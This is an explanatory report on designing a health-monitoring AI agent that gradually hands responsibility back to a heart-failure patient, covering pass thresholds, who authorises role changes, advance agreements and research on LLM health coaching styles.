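The agent needs a rule for deciding whether Joan has passed. Let *p* be the true share of mornings on which she would weigh herself without a prompt. The agent steps back if there is at least a 0.8 probability that *p* is greater than 0.8. The threshold for *p* is the 80% that Jones and colleagues used, which comes from research on taking medicines. This threshold is a convention, since they found fewer admissions at every cut-off they tried, from 60% to 90%. The required probability is how sure the clinic wants to be, and another clinic could reasonably choose a different figure.

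Before the test, the agent treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If Joan succeeds on 13 of 14 mornings, the probability that *p* is 0.8 or less is 15 × 0.8¹⁴ − 14 × 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.17. The probability that *p* is greater than 0.8 is therefore about 0.83, and she passes. If she succeeds on 9 of 14, the probability that *p* is greater than 0.8 is about 0.06, and the agent brings back the 7.30 reminder.

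Twelve successes in 14 mornings (86%) would also fail, because the probability that Joan's true rate is above 80% would be only about 0.60. Someone whose true rate was below 80% could easily do that well by luck. The agent can therefore end the test as soon as Joan misses a second morning.

If Joan passes, the 7.30 reminder stays off and the 8.30 backup remains. If she then has two misses in a row, the agent restores the 7.30 reminder the next morning, and she has to complete a new 14-day test before the agent drops it again. Worsening symptoms, a weight beyond its limit, a change of diuretic dose or a hospital admission would bring the reminder back at once, however good her record.

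The table shows how the two parts of the rule would apply to patients with different true rates, assuming each morning is independent of the last.

| True unprompted rate | Chance of passing the 14-day test | Average time until two misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 420 days |
| 90% | 58% | 110 days |
| 80% | 20% | 30 days |
| 70% | 5% | 14 days |
| 60% | 1% | 9 days |

The rule makes some capable patients wait. A patient with a true rate of 90% fails the first test four times in ten and then gets reminders for a few more weeks. A patient with a true rate of 70% will occasionally pass by luck, but she will probably be back on reminders within a few weeks. These figures treat each morning as independent, but a cold or a visit to relatives can cause several misses close together, so a clinic would need to check the figures against its own patients.

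The gap between the two triggers keeps the agent from turning the early reminder on and off every few days. Suppose it used a single threshold instead, dropping the reminder whenever Joan had managed at least 12 of the last 14 mornings and restoring it otherwise. With three misses in the past fortnight, she would get the reminder on Monday. On Tuesday the oldest miss would drop out of the count, and the reminder would stop. If she missed Wednesday, it would start again. Joan's habits would have hardly changed, so she would reasonably conclude that the agent was broken.

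Under the two-part rule, missing one isolated morning a week doesn't change whether a patient gets early reminders. That record isn't good enough to stop them or bad enough to restart them. Thermostats have the same kind of gap between their on and off thresholds so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every minute.

These numbers suit weighing, and the clinic shouldn't use them for riskier tasks. Joan would need to take her water tablet without a prompt for 31 days in a row before the clinic could put a 0.8 probability on her doing so on more than 95% of days. For a tablet like that, a permanent backup reminder is more sensible than a more sophisticated test.

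### A setback in week six

Joan scores 13 out of 14 again in weeks three and four, this time without the early reminder. She stops getting it, and week five passes without trouble.

On the Sunday of week six, no weight has arrived by 8.30. After the backup reminder, Joan enters 68.6 kg, up 0.3 kg from Saturday. On Monday she misses again and doesn't respond to the backup. By nine o'clock the agent has told the nurse about the missing weight and Sunday's late reading, and the nurse rings. Joan says she is fine. She has slept in the armchair downstairs for two nights because it was more comfortable, and the scales are upstairs.

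The nurse asks whether Joan breathes more easily in the chair, and she does. Joan goes up to weigh herself while the nurse waits, and reads out 69.5 kg. This crosses neither of the usual weight limits, but the cardiologist sees her that afternoon and raises her diuretic dose.

The agent restarts the 7.30 reminder on Tuesday. It also gives firm instructions about the water tablet again, because the dose is new. Joan still decides her own exercise plan, within whatever limits the cardiologist now sets, and the agent doesn't start sending her weight to her daughter. Joan missed weighing herself on two mornings because she was ill, not because she had forgotten how to use the scales. If the agent had recorded this only as a loss of ability, it would have sent her more reminders when she needed a doctor.

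By Thursday her weight is back in range. The nurse starts a new test at the beginning of week eight, and Joan passes it at the end of week nine. She has spent more than three weeks regaining independence she had already earned, which frustrates her. If the clinic finds that many patients lose their independence after a brief illness and get it back on the first attempt, it could shorten the second test.

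### Patients who want to keep the reminders

Some patients don't want the agent to step back, even if they could manage without it. Pelletier Visa, Monborne and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ perceptions and experiences of mHealth for home-based rehabilitation in knee osteoarthritis*, interviewed 26 people in France about exercising at home with an app. They liked choosing when and how to exercise, but many said their motivation faded without reminders, feedback or contact with a professional. One said, "I'm not motivated to do it on my own." The researchers call what people wanted "supported autonomy".

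Other patients find reminders unhelpful or irritating. *When Is Forgetting Not Forgetting?* draws on interviews with adults who have cystic fibrosis. Those who took their treatment most reliably tended to have strong routines and not need reminders, though they thought reminders could help when a treatment changed. Those who often missed treatment tended to ignore alarms or find them annoying, and one had nearly thrown a phone out of the window. More reminders may therefore do little for the patients who seem to need them most.

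Independence is one possible goal among several, so a patient who keeps her reminder hasn't necessarily failed. Joan may care more about staying out of hospital, singing in the choir and not having to think about her heart before breakfast. She can exercise autonomy by choosing to rely on a reminder, just as many people who could remember their appointments prefer to keep a diary. Even the highest level of the Patient Activation Measure describes people who are taking action but still need support to maintain it.

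Months of reminders may have created a patient's preference for them. If she has never tried a morning without one, she can't easily know whether she needs it, and the agent's maker may be happy to leave her in doubt. The clinic should offer every stable patient the fortnight with the late backup, explain that it is a trial, and ask about their preference again afterwards. Joan may find that she hardly notices the missing message, or that she spends the morning worrying that she has forgotten something.

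If she still wants the 7.30 reminder, she should have it, and the clinic should record it as her choice. She will also need a way to manage when the phone is broken or left at her sister's house, and a card by the kettle would do.

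## Agreeing the change of role with the patient and the clinician

Joan's record can show that she is ready for the agent to step back, but someone still has to approve the change. Lin and colleagues don't specify whose approval is enough. They ask that an agent acting for someone make clear when, why and under whose authority it acts, and keep enough context for others to audit it later. The agent can't state whose authority it is acting under until the clinic has decided who can approve the change.

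### Who may authorise the change

A rule could change the agent's role as soon as Joan passes her fortnight of unprompted weighing. This is quick, treats every patient alike, and takes almost none of the clinic's time once a clinician has signed the rule. But the agent works only from the data it receives, so it might count 13 mornings as unprompted when Joan's sister was staying and called her to the scales each day. Software would also have changed the terms of Joan's care without her agreement.

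A nurse who signs off each change can find out about the visiting sister with one phone call. She also becomes accountable for the decision. The main drawback is the time this takes her. If each of her 200 patients needed six sign-offs in 90 days, at three minutes each, she would spend nearly an hour of every working day on them. She would also have about 200 weight alarms a week to handle, so she would probably start approving changes without reading them.

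Joan could also ask for the change herself. She knows things that no record contains, such as how much the morning message annoys her, and she should have a say in what happens in her own kitchen. But people ask for less help when they feel well, and in heart failure feeling well is weak evidence of recovery. Other patients will never ask, because nobody has told them that the agent's role can change.

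*Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) expects clinicians and patients to keep final authority, and argues that designers should match an agent's autonomy to the complexity of the task and the roles of the people involved. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study with professionals who work to reduce cardiac risk, found that how much autonomy they would accept in an AI system depended on their role and the context. It also cites earlier research in which patients' preferences varied with perceived risk and over time. A clinic could therefore set its defaults by risk and ask patients about their preferences again every month or two. No trial has tested the defaults suggested below.

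| Change | Example | Who authorises it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk: Joan can still do a missed task later that morning | Ending the 7.30 weighing reminder | Joan agrees, and the agent applies a rule the nurse has already signed | The reminder stays |
| Medium risk: a slip could harm Joan within days | Ending the first reminder for the water tablet but keeping a late backup | Joan and the nurse both agree | The agent keeps its present role and asks again after two working days |
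| High risk: the clinic would watch less closely | Weekly weighing instead of daily | The cardiologist, after talking to Joan | Daily weighing continues |
| Stepping in | Firm instructions after a jump in weight | The agent, at once, on triggers that Joan and the nurse agreed beforehand | The firmer role stays until the nurse reviews it |
| More help | Joan wants her reminders back | Joan alone | The agent restores them the same day |

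If a third of the sign-offs fell in the medium and high rows, the nurse would spend about 20 minutes a day on them. The agent can wait for an answer before it starts directing Joan less. If she needs more direction, it has to act without waiting, because a delay could put her in hospital.

Joan can still switch off any reminder herself, regardless of the table. The nurse then gets a note that Joan chose this, so that nobody assumes she passed a test.

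### The handover conversation and the note

On the Monday of week ten, after Joan has entered her weight, the agent proposes the change. "I'd like to work with you differently, if you agree. You weighed yourself without my early message on 13 of the last 14 mornings, and your nurse is happy to go ahead. I'd keep the 7.30 message off and stop sending you a task list each morning. On Sundays we'd look at the week together, and you'd choose what to change within your plan."

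Joan asks whether that means nobody is checking any more. "Your nurse still gets your weight every day," the agent replies. "If it isn't there by nine, or it goes past your limit, she'll ring you, as she does now. I'll still remind you about the water tablet. You can have the old arrangement back the same day by telling me or ringing the clinic. Your nurse can switch it back too, and I'll switch it back myself if your weight jumps, your symptoms get worse, your dose changes or you miss two mornings running."

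Then the agent checks that she has understood. "Suppose you get up on Thursday and there's no message from me. What would you take that to mean?" Joan says she would think everything was fine. "It only means I've left the weighing to you," the agent says. "I can't tell how you are until you've done it." Joan agrees to the change, provided the review isn't on a Sunday, when her daughter visits. The agent moves it to Saturday and sends this note to the clinic.

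| Heading | Note |
|---|---|
| What changes | From Tuesday: no 7.30 weighing reminder, no morning task list, a joint review every Saturday |
| What stays | Doses, daily weighing, all alarm limits, the 8.30 backup, the nurse's call if no weight arrives by nine, water tablet reminders |
| Why | 13 of 14 unprompted weights; weight in range since the relapse in week six; no new symptoms; Joan wants the change |
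| Who agreed | The nurse, last Friday; Joan, today |
| Who can reverse it, and how | Joan, by telling the agent or ringing the clinic; the nurse or cardiologist, on the clinic's screen; the agent, if weight jumps, symptoms worsen, the diuretic dose changes or Joan misses two mornings in a row |
| What to follow up | Joan first took a morning without messages to mean that all was well. Please ask her again at the next call |
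| Next review | Week 14 |

The conversation contains several promises, and a language model can make promises it has no way to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) includes a method for finding promises in an assistant's messages. It counts "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" as a promise, but not "I can help you set reminders", which only describes an ability. The method also labels what should trigger the promised action, such as a time, an outside event or the user's next message. A clinic could apply the same labels before the handover and check that each promise has a working timer or alert to trigger it. "I'll keep an eye on you" would fail this check because it has no specific trigger.

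### What a silent change hides

If the agent had simply stopped sending the morning messages that Joan and the nurse relied on, Joan might have decided that she no longer needed to weigh herself, or assumed that the agent was still monitoring her and had found nothing wrong. The nurse, believing that the agent still reminded Joan at 7.30, would have taken a missing weight to mean that Joan had ignored the reminder, and might have suspected illness or a bad mood when Joan had only forgotten.

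*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) argues that the effect of AI agents on the balance of power between patients and doctors will probably depend on how people communicate and interpret the agents' authority. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, describe how AI can alter a care relationship through authority, timing and visibility. Their short position paper draws on their earlier studies of peer support in mental health and of advance care planning, in which people record their wishes for a time when they can't decide.

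In the advance care planning study, people tried prototype agents meant to represent their values. They asked whether the agent would make *their* decision or the *right* one. If it seemed to improve on what they had said, they saw it as an authority, even though it had no formal power. Joan could mistakenly see her agent the same way if it congratulated her on having "earned" her independence, because that would imply that the agent grants it.

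People wanted fixed limits for decisions that would take effect in a future crisis, but flexibility in live conversation. The handover can therefore be an informal conversation, but any agreement about a future emergency should keep the exact words the patient approved.

Visibility is harder to get right in Joan's case. Sim and Choo report that people often found AI supportive when it stayed in the background and spoke only if asked. Joan's agent moves into the background too, but the monitoring continues, and she needs to know that. A permanent line on her screen would be enough: "Your nurse receives your weight every morning."

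Sim and Choo want designers to make clear whether an AI system is advising, collaborating or representing someone, and what its limits are. They call this "relational legibility" and think it may matter more in care than an explanation of how the model produced its answer. They also want people to be able to trace who is responsible for a decision that AI has influenced. These are good requirements for the handover note, but the paper reports no measurements and neither study involved daily monitoring, so a clinic can't learn from it whether announcing a change of role prevents mistakes.

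### A steady manner and a changing role

Announcing the change also helps reconcile two requirements in the framework of Lin and colleagues. The "relationship" dimension of its coherence layer requires stable patterns of interaction, and the suggested test is whether the agent's tone, references and framing stay predictable from one session to the next. The agency layer, however, requires the agent to change how much it guides and initiates. An evaluator who compared Joan's messages from week one and week ten could therefore mark the agent down for a change that the framework requires.

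Much of the conflict disappears if the agent's manner stays the same while its role changes. In both roles, the agent should speak to Joan in the same voice and with the same courtesy, use the same names for her tablets, give a reason with each request, and remember choir practice. If it were curt while directing and warm while planning, its return to giving instructions after her relapse would feel like a punishment.

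Some of the conflict remains, because after two months of instructions Joan will notice when the agent starts asking questions instead. Under another of the framework's dimensions, persistence, established information should stay consistent "except when explicitly revised", and the clinic can apply the same exception to the agent's role. If the agent tells Joan on Monday that its role is changing, she can predict Tuesday's messages even though they differ from last week's. This works only if changes are rare, which is another reason to avoid a rule that switches the role every few days.

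### Illnesses that do not improve in a straight line

Joan had one relapse before week ten. In Lin and colleagues' other two cases, setbacks are a normal part of the illness.

Endometriosis is a chronic inflammatory condition that causes pelvic pain, fatigue and gut symptoms and can affect fertility. The agent in this case gives more structured guidance when symptoms escalate or the patient is confused, and reflects with her on her symptoms as she learns to recognise their patterns. If a treatment stops working, the agent is meant to revise its assumptions before blaming her for not following the treatment. It must also adjust if her priority moves from controlling pain to planning a pregnancy. Flares return, so the agent's role would change many times. A full handover each time would be tiresome for someone in pain who already knows her illness well. She would do better to agree once on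 what the agent does during and between flares, and how she will tell it that a flare has started.

In anxiety and depression, a person's state can shift quickly, and clinicians may be involved rarely or not at all. The agent might work on goals and skills when the person is stable, then simplify its messages and encourage contact with a clinician when the person is in distress. Depression can weaken the motivation and planning needed to make choices, so options a person welcomed one month may be too much the next. Yet Lin and colleagues warn that removing all choice can foster helplessness. The agent can preserve some choice by asking one small question, such as "Shall we talk now or at six?"

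The agent in this case also tracks behaviour such as responding to prompts or starting coping exercises alone, but calling this decision-making capacity stretches the term too far. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe capacity as a person's ability to accept or refuse treatment in keeping with what matters most to her. A person who ignores her phone for three days may still have that ability. Her silence can justify simpler messages or a call from a clinician, but a clinician has to assess whether she has capacity for the particular decision she faces.

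If no clinician is involved, nobody can approve a riskier change, so the agent should limit itself to changes the person can make and undo herself. In its firmer role, it should mainly urge her to get human help.

### Advance agreements

A patient can decide while she is well what the agent may do when she is unwell. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes advance agreements of this kind for people who use chatbots for mental health support, an idea borrowed from community crisis services. The chatbot would ask new users about their preferences and the people they can turn to, and use the answers later.

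OpenAI has offered a narrow version of this to adult ChatGPT users since May 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a user can name one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them first. Joan's clinic could copy both safeguards by asking her daughter to accept the role in advance and by telling Joan before notifying her daughter.

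Joan's agreement, written with the nurse in week ten, might read: "If my weight passes its limit, or I miss two mornings and don't answer, be blunt and don't give me options. Get the nurse to ring me. If she can't reach me within an hour, ring my daughter and tell her only that I'm not answering. Don't tell her my weight. This runs for three months, and I can cancel it whenever I like."

Psychiatry has a stronger version, the self-binding directive, in which a person consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she specifies. No agreement with an agent should go that far, but the Dutch law on these directives provides a useful checklist. Scholten and colleagues explain that a directive must state the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping. Under the Dutch procedure, legal authorisation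 to act on a directive can take more than four weeks, so Joan's agreement must already have every approval it needs when her weight jumps.

### Evidence from psychiatric advance directives

A psychiatric advance directive records a person's treatment preferences for a future crisis. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial with 394 people. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had had a compulsory admission in the past year. Half received a directive form and could get help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. The share with any psychiatric admission, voluntary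 or not, differed much less (35.7% and 39.9%).

The directives themselves may explain only part of the difference in compulsory admissions. In the group offered help, 107 of 196 people completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 cases. That group had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission than the control group. To account for that difference alone, nearly every directive used would have had to prevent a compulsory admission. The conversations with peer workers may have helped people who never used their directive.

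English trials of joint crisis plans, which patients draw up with their clinical team, had conflicting results. Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013), in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*, cite an exploratory trial in which 13% of patients with a plan came under compulsory powers, compared with 27% without one. In their own trial of 569 people, 18% of those with a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 20% without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Advance decision-making in mental health* suggests that the results may have differed because of clinicians' commitment. In the exploratory trial, most of the clinical teams knew the nurse who arranged the plans, and most clinicians took an active part. In the larger trial, the teams didn't know the people arranging the plans, and many clinicians disengaged.

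Pooled results still favour such documents. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses that found 25% and 23% fewer involuntary commitments. But getting people to write and use the documents is hard. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, describe a London mental health service that had created 77 when they reported. Staff said that large caseloads left them too little time, and patients doubted that anyone would find or honour the documents in a crisis.

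*Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* proposes making directives digital so that they are easier to find. An agent can store Joan's agreement and detect the weight gain that triggers it, but it can't supply the clinicians' commitment. A nurse who has never read the agreement won't know why Joan's phone is suddenly sending her blunt messages. All these trials concerned severe mental illness and none involved an AI agent, so Joan's clinic can learn from them about drafting and follow-up but can't use them to estimate how much an agreement would help her.

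### When the patient changes her mind

In week 12, Joan's weight passes its limit. The agent stops offering her options, as she had asked, and tells her to sit down and answer three questions about her breathing. She tells it to leave her alone and not to dare ring her daughter, which conflicts with her earlier request.

Many people with experience of severe illness would want their earlier decision to prevail over a later one. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 565 people with the condition. They found that 82% endorsed self-binding, mostly because illness distorts their thinking. This figure may overstate support, since only 5.6% of those who received the survey completed it and the question began by saying that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea.

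Of the minority who rejected self-binding (65 people), 26 told Gergel and colleagues that their thinking when unwell was still valid, which is the objection that matters for Joan. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* discusses the view of the theorist Brock, who calls precommitment a "tyranny of the present" because it stops a person from revising her plans later. He objects to it when nothing is wrong with her later decision-making.

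Law and medical ethics mostly give a patient's later decision priority over an earlier one while she has capacity. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain implants, notes that advance directives generally don't bind a competent person who has changed her mind. *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* (Halliday and McHale, 2025) explains that people in England can refuse treatment in advance of losing capacity. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss doctors may depart from a directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, but they must record why.

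This is difficult in practice because an advance agreement is most useful at the first warning signs, when the patient is most likely to still have capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) concludes that compulsory care at a patient's own earlier request isn't justified if there is significant doubt about its benefit or her capacity. An agent's assessment of capacity from text messages will nearly always be in doubt.

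Joan's agreement should therefore allow the agent to act but leave her able to stop it. The agent can remind her of it once: "Two weeks ago you asked me to be blunt if this happened. Do you still want that?" For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients, 13 professionals and one policy expert in the Netherlands. They heard that a directive can work this way, by reminding people of their own considered wishes so that they accept treatment voluntarily. If Joan still says no, the agent stops pressing her and doesn't ring her daughter. It tells Joan that the nurse will hear about the weight and the refusal, as the safety floor requires. The nurse decides whether someone needs to assess her capacity.

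If Joan doesn't answer, she hasn't withdrawn any part of the agreement, so the agent should follow it exactly, including calling her daughter. Afterwards, Joan and the nurse should reread it, because she will now know what it is like to have the agent carry it out, which she could only guess when she wrote it.

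## Planning care together once the patient is stable

At the handover, Joan agreed that she and the agent would review her week every Saturday and that she would choose what to change within her care plan. If the agent uses the review to lecture or quiz her, she will soon stop opening it.

### The joint planning session

The agent first checks whether the session should happen at all. If Joan's weight is past its limit, her symptoms are worse or her diuretic dose has just changed, the nurse calls her and planning waits. Otherwise the session can follow these steps, which no trial has tested as a sequence:

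1. The agent reviews the week's trends in two or three sentences, including anything unwelcome, such as a late tablet.
2. It asks Joan what she makes of them before it offers an explanation. She may know that a half-kilo rise followed a salty birthday dinner. The agent records her explanation, but this doesn't cancel an alarm.
3. Joan names her goal in her own words, and the agent repeats it back to check. "Sing in the concert" is her goal, while "meet fluid targets" is the clinic's.
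4. The agent asks for her ideas and then adds its own, with what each option would cost her as well as what she would gain. Leaving things as they are is always an option. The agent marks anything a clinician would have to approve, so that Joan doesn't set her heart on something the cardiologist then refuses.
5. Joan chooses, or puts off choosing. If she asks what the agent would suggest, it answers and gives its reason, because dodging a direct question does nothing for her autonomy.
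6. Together they turn the choice into a plan with an action, a time, a place and a fallback. If a part is missing, the agent asks about it, one question at a time.
7. The agent sends the nurse whatever needs a clinician, as specific questions with a date by which Joan needs the answers. Until they arrive, that part of the plan is provisional.

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weekly check-in for people who want to exercise more. Its AI coach goes over the user's view of the week alongside smartwatch data. If the user completed the plan, the coach asks what helped and may suggest doing a little more. If not, it returns to the user's reasons and obstacles and proposes something easier. Joan's agent can copy most of this, but it can't raise her exercise beyond the limits her cardiologist has set.

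In many weeks there will be nothing to decide, and the session can end within a minute. Jörke and colleagues found that many users began giving one-word replies as the coach's questions became repetitive.

### Planning a trip

On the first Saturday, the agent starts with the readings. "Your weight stayed between 67.9 and 68.3 kilos, and you reported no swelling. You took Thursday's water tablet at ten to two, just before your cut-off. What do you make of that?" Joan says she had choir practice, and if she had taken the tablet at breakfast, she would have been in and out of the hall all morning.

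Then she mentions that the choir is going to a festival in five weeks and that she is about to tell them she can't come, which no reading could have shown. The trip is three nights, with five hours on a bus each way.

The agent asks Joan, "If the tablet weren't a problem, would you want to go?" She says she would, very much. She wants to sing in the concert and sit on the bus with the other altos, who have done her shopping since she came home. The agent repeats both wishes and asks whether she has any ideas about the tablet. She says she could skip it on travel days.

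"I can't help you plan to skip a tablet, but I can ask your cardiologist about it," the agent replies. "There are also ways to go while still taking it. Would you like to see some?" She says she would.

| Option | What Joan gains | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Bus with the choir, tablet on arrival at one o'clock | The company; no extra fare | A long delay would make her miss the two o'clock cut-off; she would keep leaving the afternoon rehearsal |
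| Train, tablet at eight | A toilet close by; a quieter afternoon | $45 more, a change of trains with luggage, and no altos |
| Her daughter drives her to the concert for one night | Stops whenever she likes; less time away | Most of the festival; her daughter has to be free |
| Staying at home this time | No change to her routine | The concert |

Joan wants to take the bus, but she doesn't want to spend the rehearsal walking to the toilet. She suggests an option that isn't on the list. She'll be awake at five anyway, so she could weigh herself and take the tablet then, and most of the toilet trips would be over before the bus leaves at eight. Her plan allows any time before two o'clock, but whoever wrote it probably didn't consider a time as early as five in the morning. The agent adds her idea to the plan and marks the time for the nurse to confirm.

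Next, the agent looks for gaps in the plan. It asks how Joan will weigh herself while she's away, and she decides to pack her own scales. It then asks what she would do if she needed extra pillows on the second night. She says she would call the clinic straight away rather than wait until she got home. The agent agrees, and adds that she should call 911 first if she is severely breathless at rest.

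The agent saves the plan and sends the nurse four questions. Is Joan well enough to go? May she take the tablet at five on the two travel days? Can she move the blood test due that week? Will the clinic write a letter listing her medicines, in case another hospital has to treat her? Joan's deposit is refundable for another two weeks, so the agent asks for answers within ten days.

This example shows why the agent should ask for Joan's ideas. If it had only offered its list, she would probably have picked one of the four options and liked it less. The trip is invented, though, and another patient with heart failure might not be fit to travel.

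### Motivational interviewing and facilitative coaching

When the agent asks about the festival, it borrows from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Mair, 2026) describes four stages. The counsellor builds trust, agrees with the client on what to talk about, draws out the client's reasons, and only then helps make a plan.

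Throughout, the counsellor listens for "change talk", such as "I want to walk more", and "sustain talk", which favours leaving things as they are. Suppose Joan says, "I know I ought to walk more, but by four o'clock I'm worn out." An adviser would tell her to walk in the morning. A motivational interviewer might offer a reflection, such as "You'd like to be out walking, and by four there's nothing left," and then wait. This gives Joan a chance to say what she wants, and she may come up with the morning walk herself. When a patient has heart failure, the agent must also ask whether the tiredness is new.

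Facilitative coaching is a broader term for guiding people towards their own solutions. A facilitative coach can still make recommendations, but tries to understand the person's situation first. For *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 professional coaches, who described a constant tension between making a recommendation and finding out more about the person.

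Motivational interviewing suits people who are undecided. Joan has already said she wants to go to the festival, so asking her more about why would only delay her. The method will be more useful when they discuss exercise, which she half wants to do and half dreads.

### Why a language model tends to give advice

Developers train standard chat models to give useful answers, so the models tend to offer a solution straight away. To create a directive coach, Srinivas and colleagues just told Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a health coach. The other styles took more work because a single prompt could not reliably control when the model should stop asking questions and start making recommendations.

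Jörke's team had the same trouble with a plain model. He says in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* that it strayed off topic, made assumptions about users and was "very prone to giving unsolicited advice". Researchers at Flinders University tested ChatGPT-4 on simulated patients and found it departed from best practice in motivational interviewing, according to mivision's *AI Not Ready to Coach Health Future* (2025).

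Those are old models, but newer ones still do it. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a detailed scoring guide for motivational interviewing and had it coach simulated clients. On average, 12.5% of its sentences contained errors such as unsolicited advice, leading questions or premature planning, and 25.5% did with clients who resisted generic suggestions.

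Developers usually address this by splitting the work into steps. In the Stanford coach, one step selects a strategy, such as an open question or a reflection, and another writes the reply. A separate set of prompts keeps the conversation on topic. Mair tested a similar system with 18 healthy adults, who role-played inactive people and also talked to a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. An expert who read the transcripts judged the system's technique comparable to the human coach's and better than the scripted chatbot's. However, participants' ratings of the three did not differ significantly, and some thought the system reflected their words back too often. Developers can evidently get a model to follow the method, but users may not notice or care.

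### A comparison of directive, questioning and facilitative coaches

Srinivas and colleagues at Google ran the most direct comparison of coaching styles. Each of 31 participants picked an everyday problem with sleep, fitness or habits, discussed it with five coaches in random order, and then ranked the coaches.

All five coaches used the same language model. One was directive. Two mainly asked questions and held back their recommendations, and two were facilitative, with separate checks for when to recommend something and when to finish. Each pair had a basic version and an "expert" version that explored people's motives and used more encouraging language.

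A facilitative coach ranked first for 67.7% of participants, with 41.9% preferring the expert version and 25.8% the basic version. The directive coach ranked in the top two for 41.9% of participants, but the expert questioner did so for only one person (3.2%). Participants cut short well over half of their conversations with the questioning coaches, about a quarter of those with the directive coach, and fewer than a fifth of those with the facilitative coaches.

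The expert questioner failed even though it had the warmer manner. The basic questioner, which offered less encouragement and explored motives less, ranked in the top two for 35.5% of participants. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that people value a coach's style only when the coach understands their goal, learns their constraints and gives relevant recommendations. Without that, encouragement irritated people. If Joan's agent has to choose, it should offer something useful about the bus rather than sound collaborative.

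The result gives little guidance on patients like Joan. Thirty of the 31 participants were under 45, and the study did not require them to be recovering from a health problem. All the participants who ranked the directive coach first had at least moderate experience with chatbots, but only seven people in the study had less than that, so the pattern may be due to chance. Most importantly, the study measured which coach people liked after one conversation, not whether they slept better or exercised more, and a patient could easily prefer the coach that helps her less.

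### Effects on beliefs, plans and behaviour

In a longer study, Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 adults who weren't very active to one of two versions of their exercise app for four weeks. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's screen that grew as people completed their activities. Only one version had the AI coach and used the language model to write plans, summaries and messages.

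People with the coach became more convinced that their activity was good for their health. Their average score rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for people without the coach. In interviews, they described enjoying exercise more and being easier on themselves when they missed a session. But the survey scores for enjoyment hardly differed, rising by 0.3 points with the coach and 0.2 without, and the researchers didn't test any of the survey results for statistical significance. Confidence in being able to exercise regularly did not change in either group.

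Activity increased about as much without the coach as with it. Across both groups, people walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share getting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The group with the coach gained somewhat fewer steps but lost less of the gain from week to week. Both differences could be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect. People mostly credited the plans, the reminders and the garden with keeping them going.

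Jörke and colleagues suggest that a change in beliefs may lead to lasting changes in behaviour later, which is possible but untested here. Joan could also come to feel better about how she looks after herself without doing it any better, so the clinic can't rely on her satisfaction as a sign that the Saturday sessions are working.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot can help people turn a wish into a plan. They randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a form, explaining what makes a good goal and plan and leaving people to write their own. The others led people through the process step by step. Some of these also gave suggestions (three examples tailored to the person's goal) or feedback (questions about whatever was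 missing, such as a date). Independent coders scored how specific the goals were and how complete the plans were, and participants rated their own intention to act.

| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | Complete plan (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
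| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Guidance helped, and feedback helped much more. Adding suggestions to guidance made no measurable difference. These results support having Joan's agent ask how she will weigh herself at the hotel, and they suggest that a list of ideas alone may not help much.

But people who used the full chatbot had less intention to carry out their plans than people who had filled in the form, by about half a standard deviation, even though their plans were much more complete. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have shown people how much effort their goal would take, or that the chatbot's involvement may have made the goal feel less like their own. The first effect could be useful to Joan, because it's better for her to discover in advance that she doesn't want to get up at five. The second would defeat the purpose of the session. The results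 don't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers didn't follow up to see what people did.

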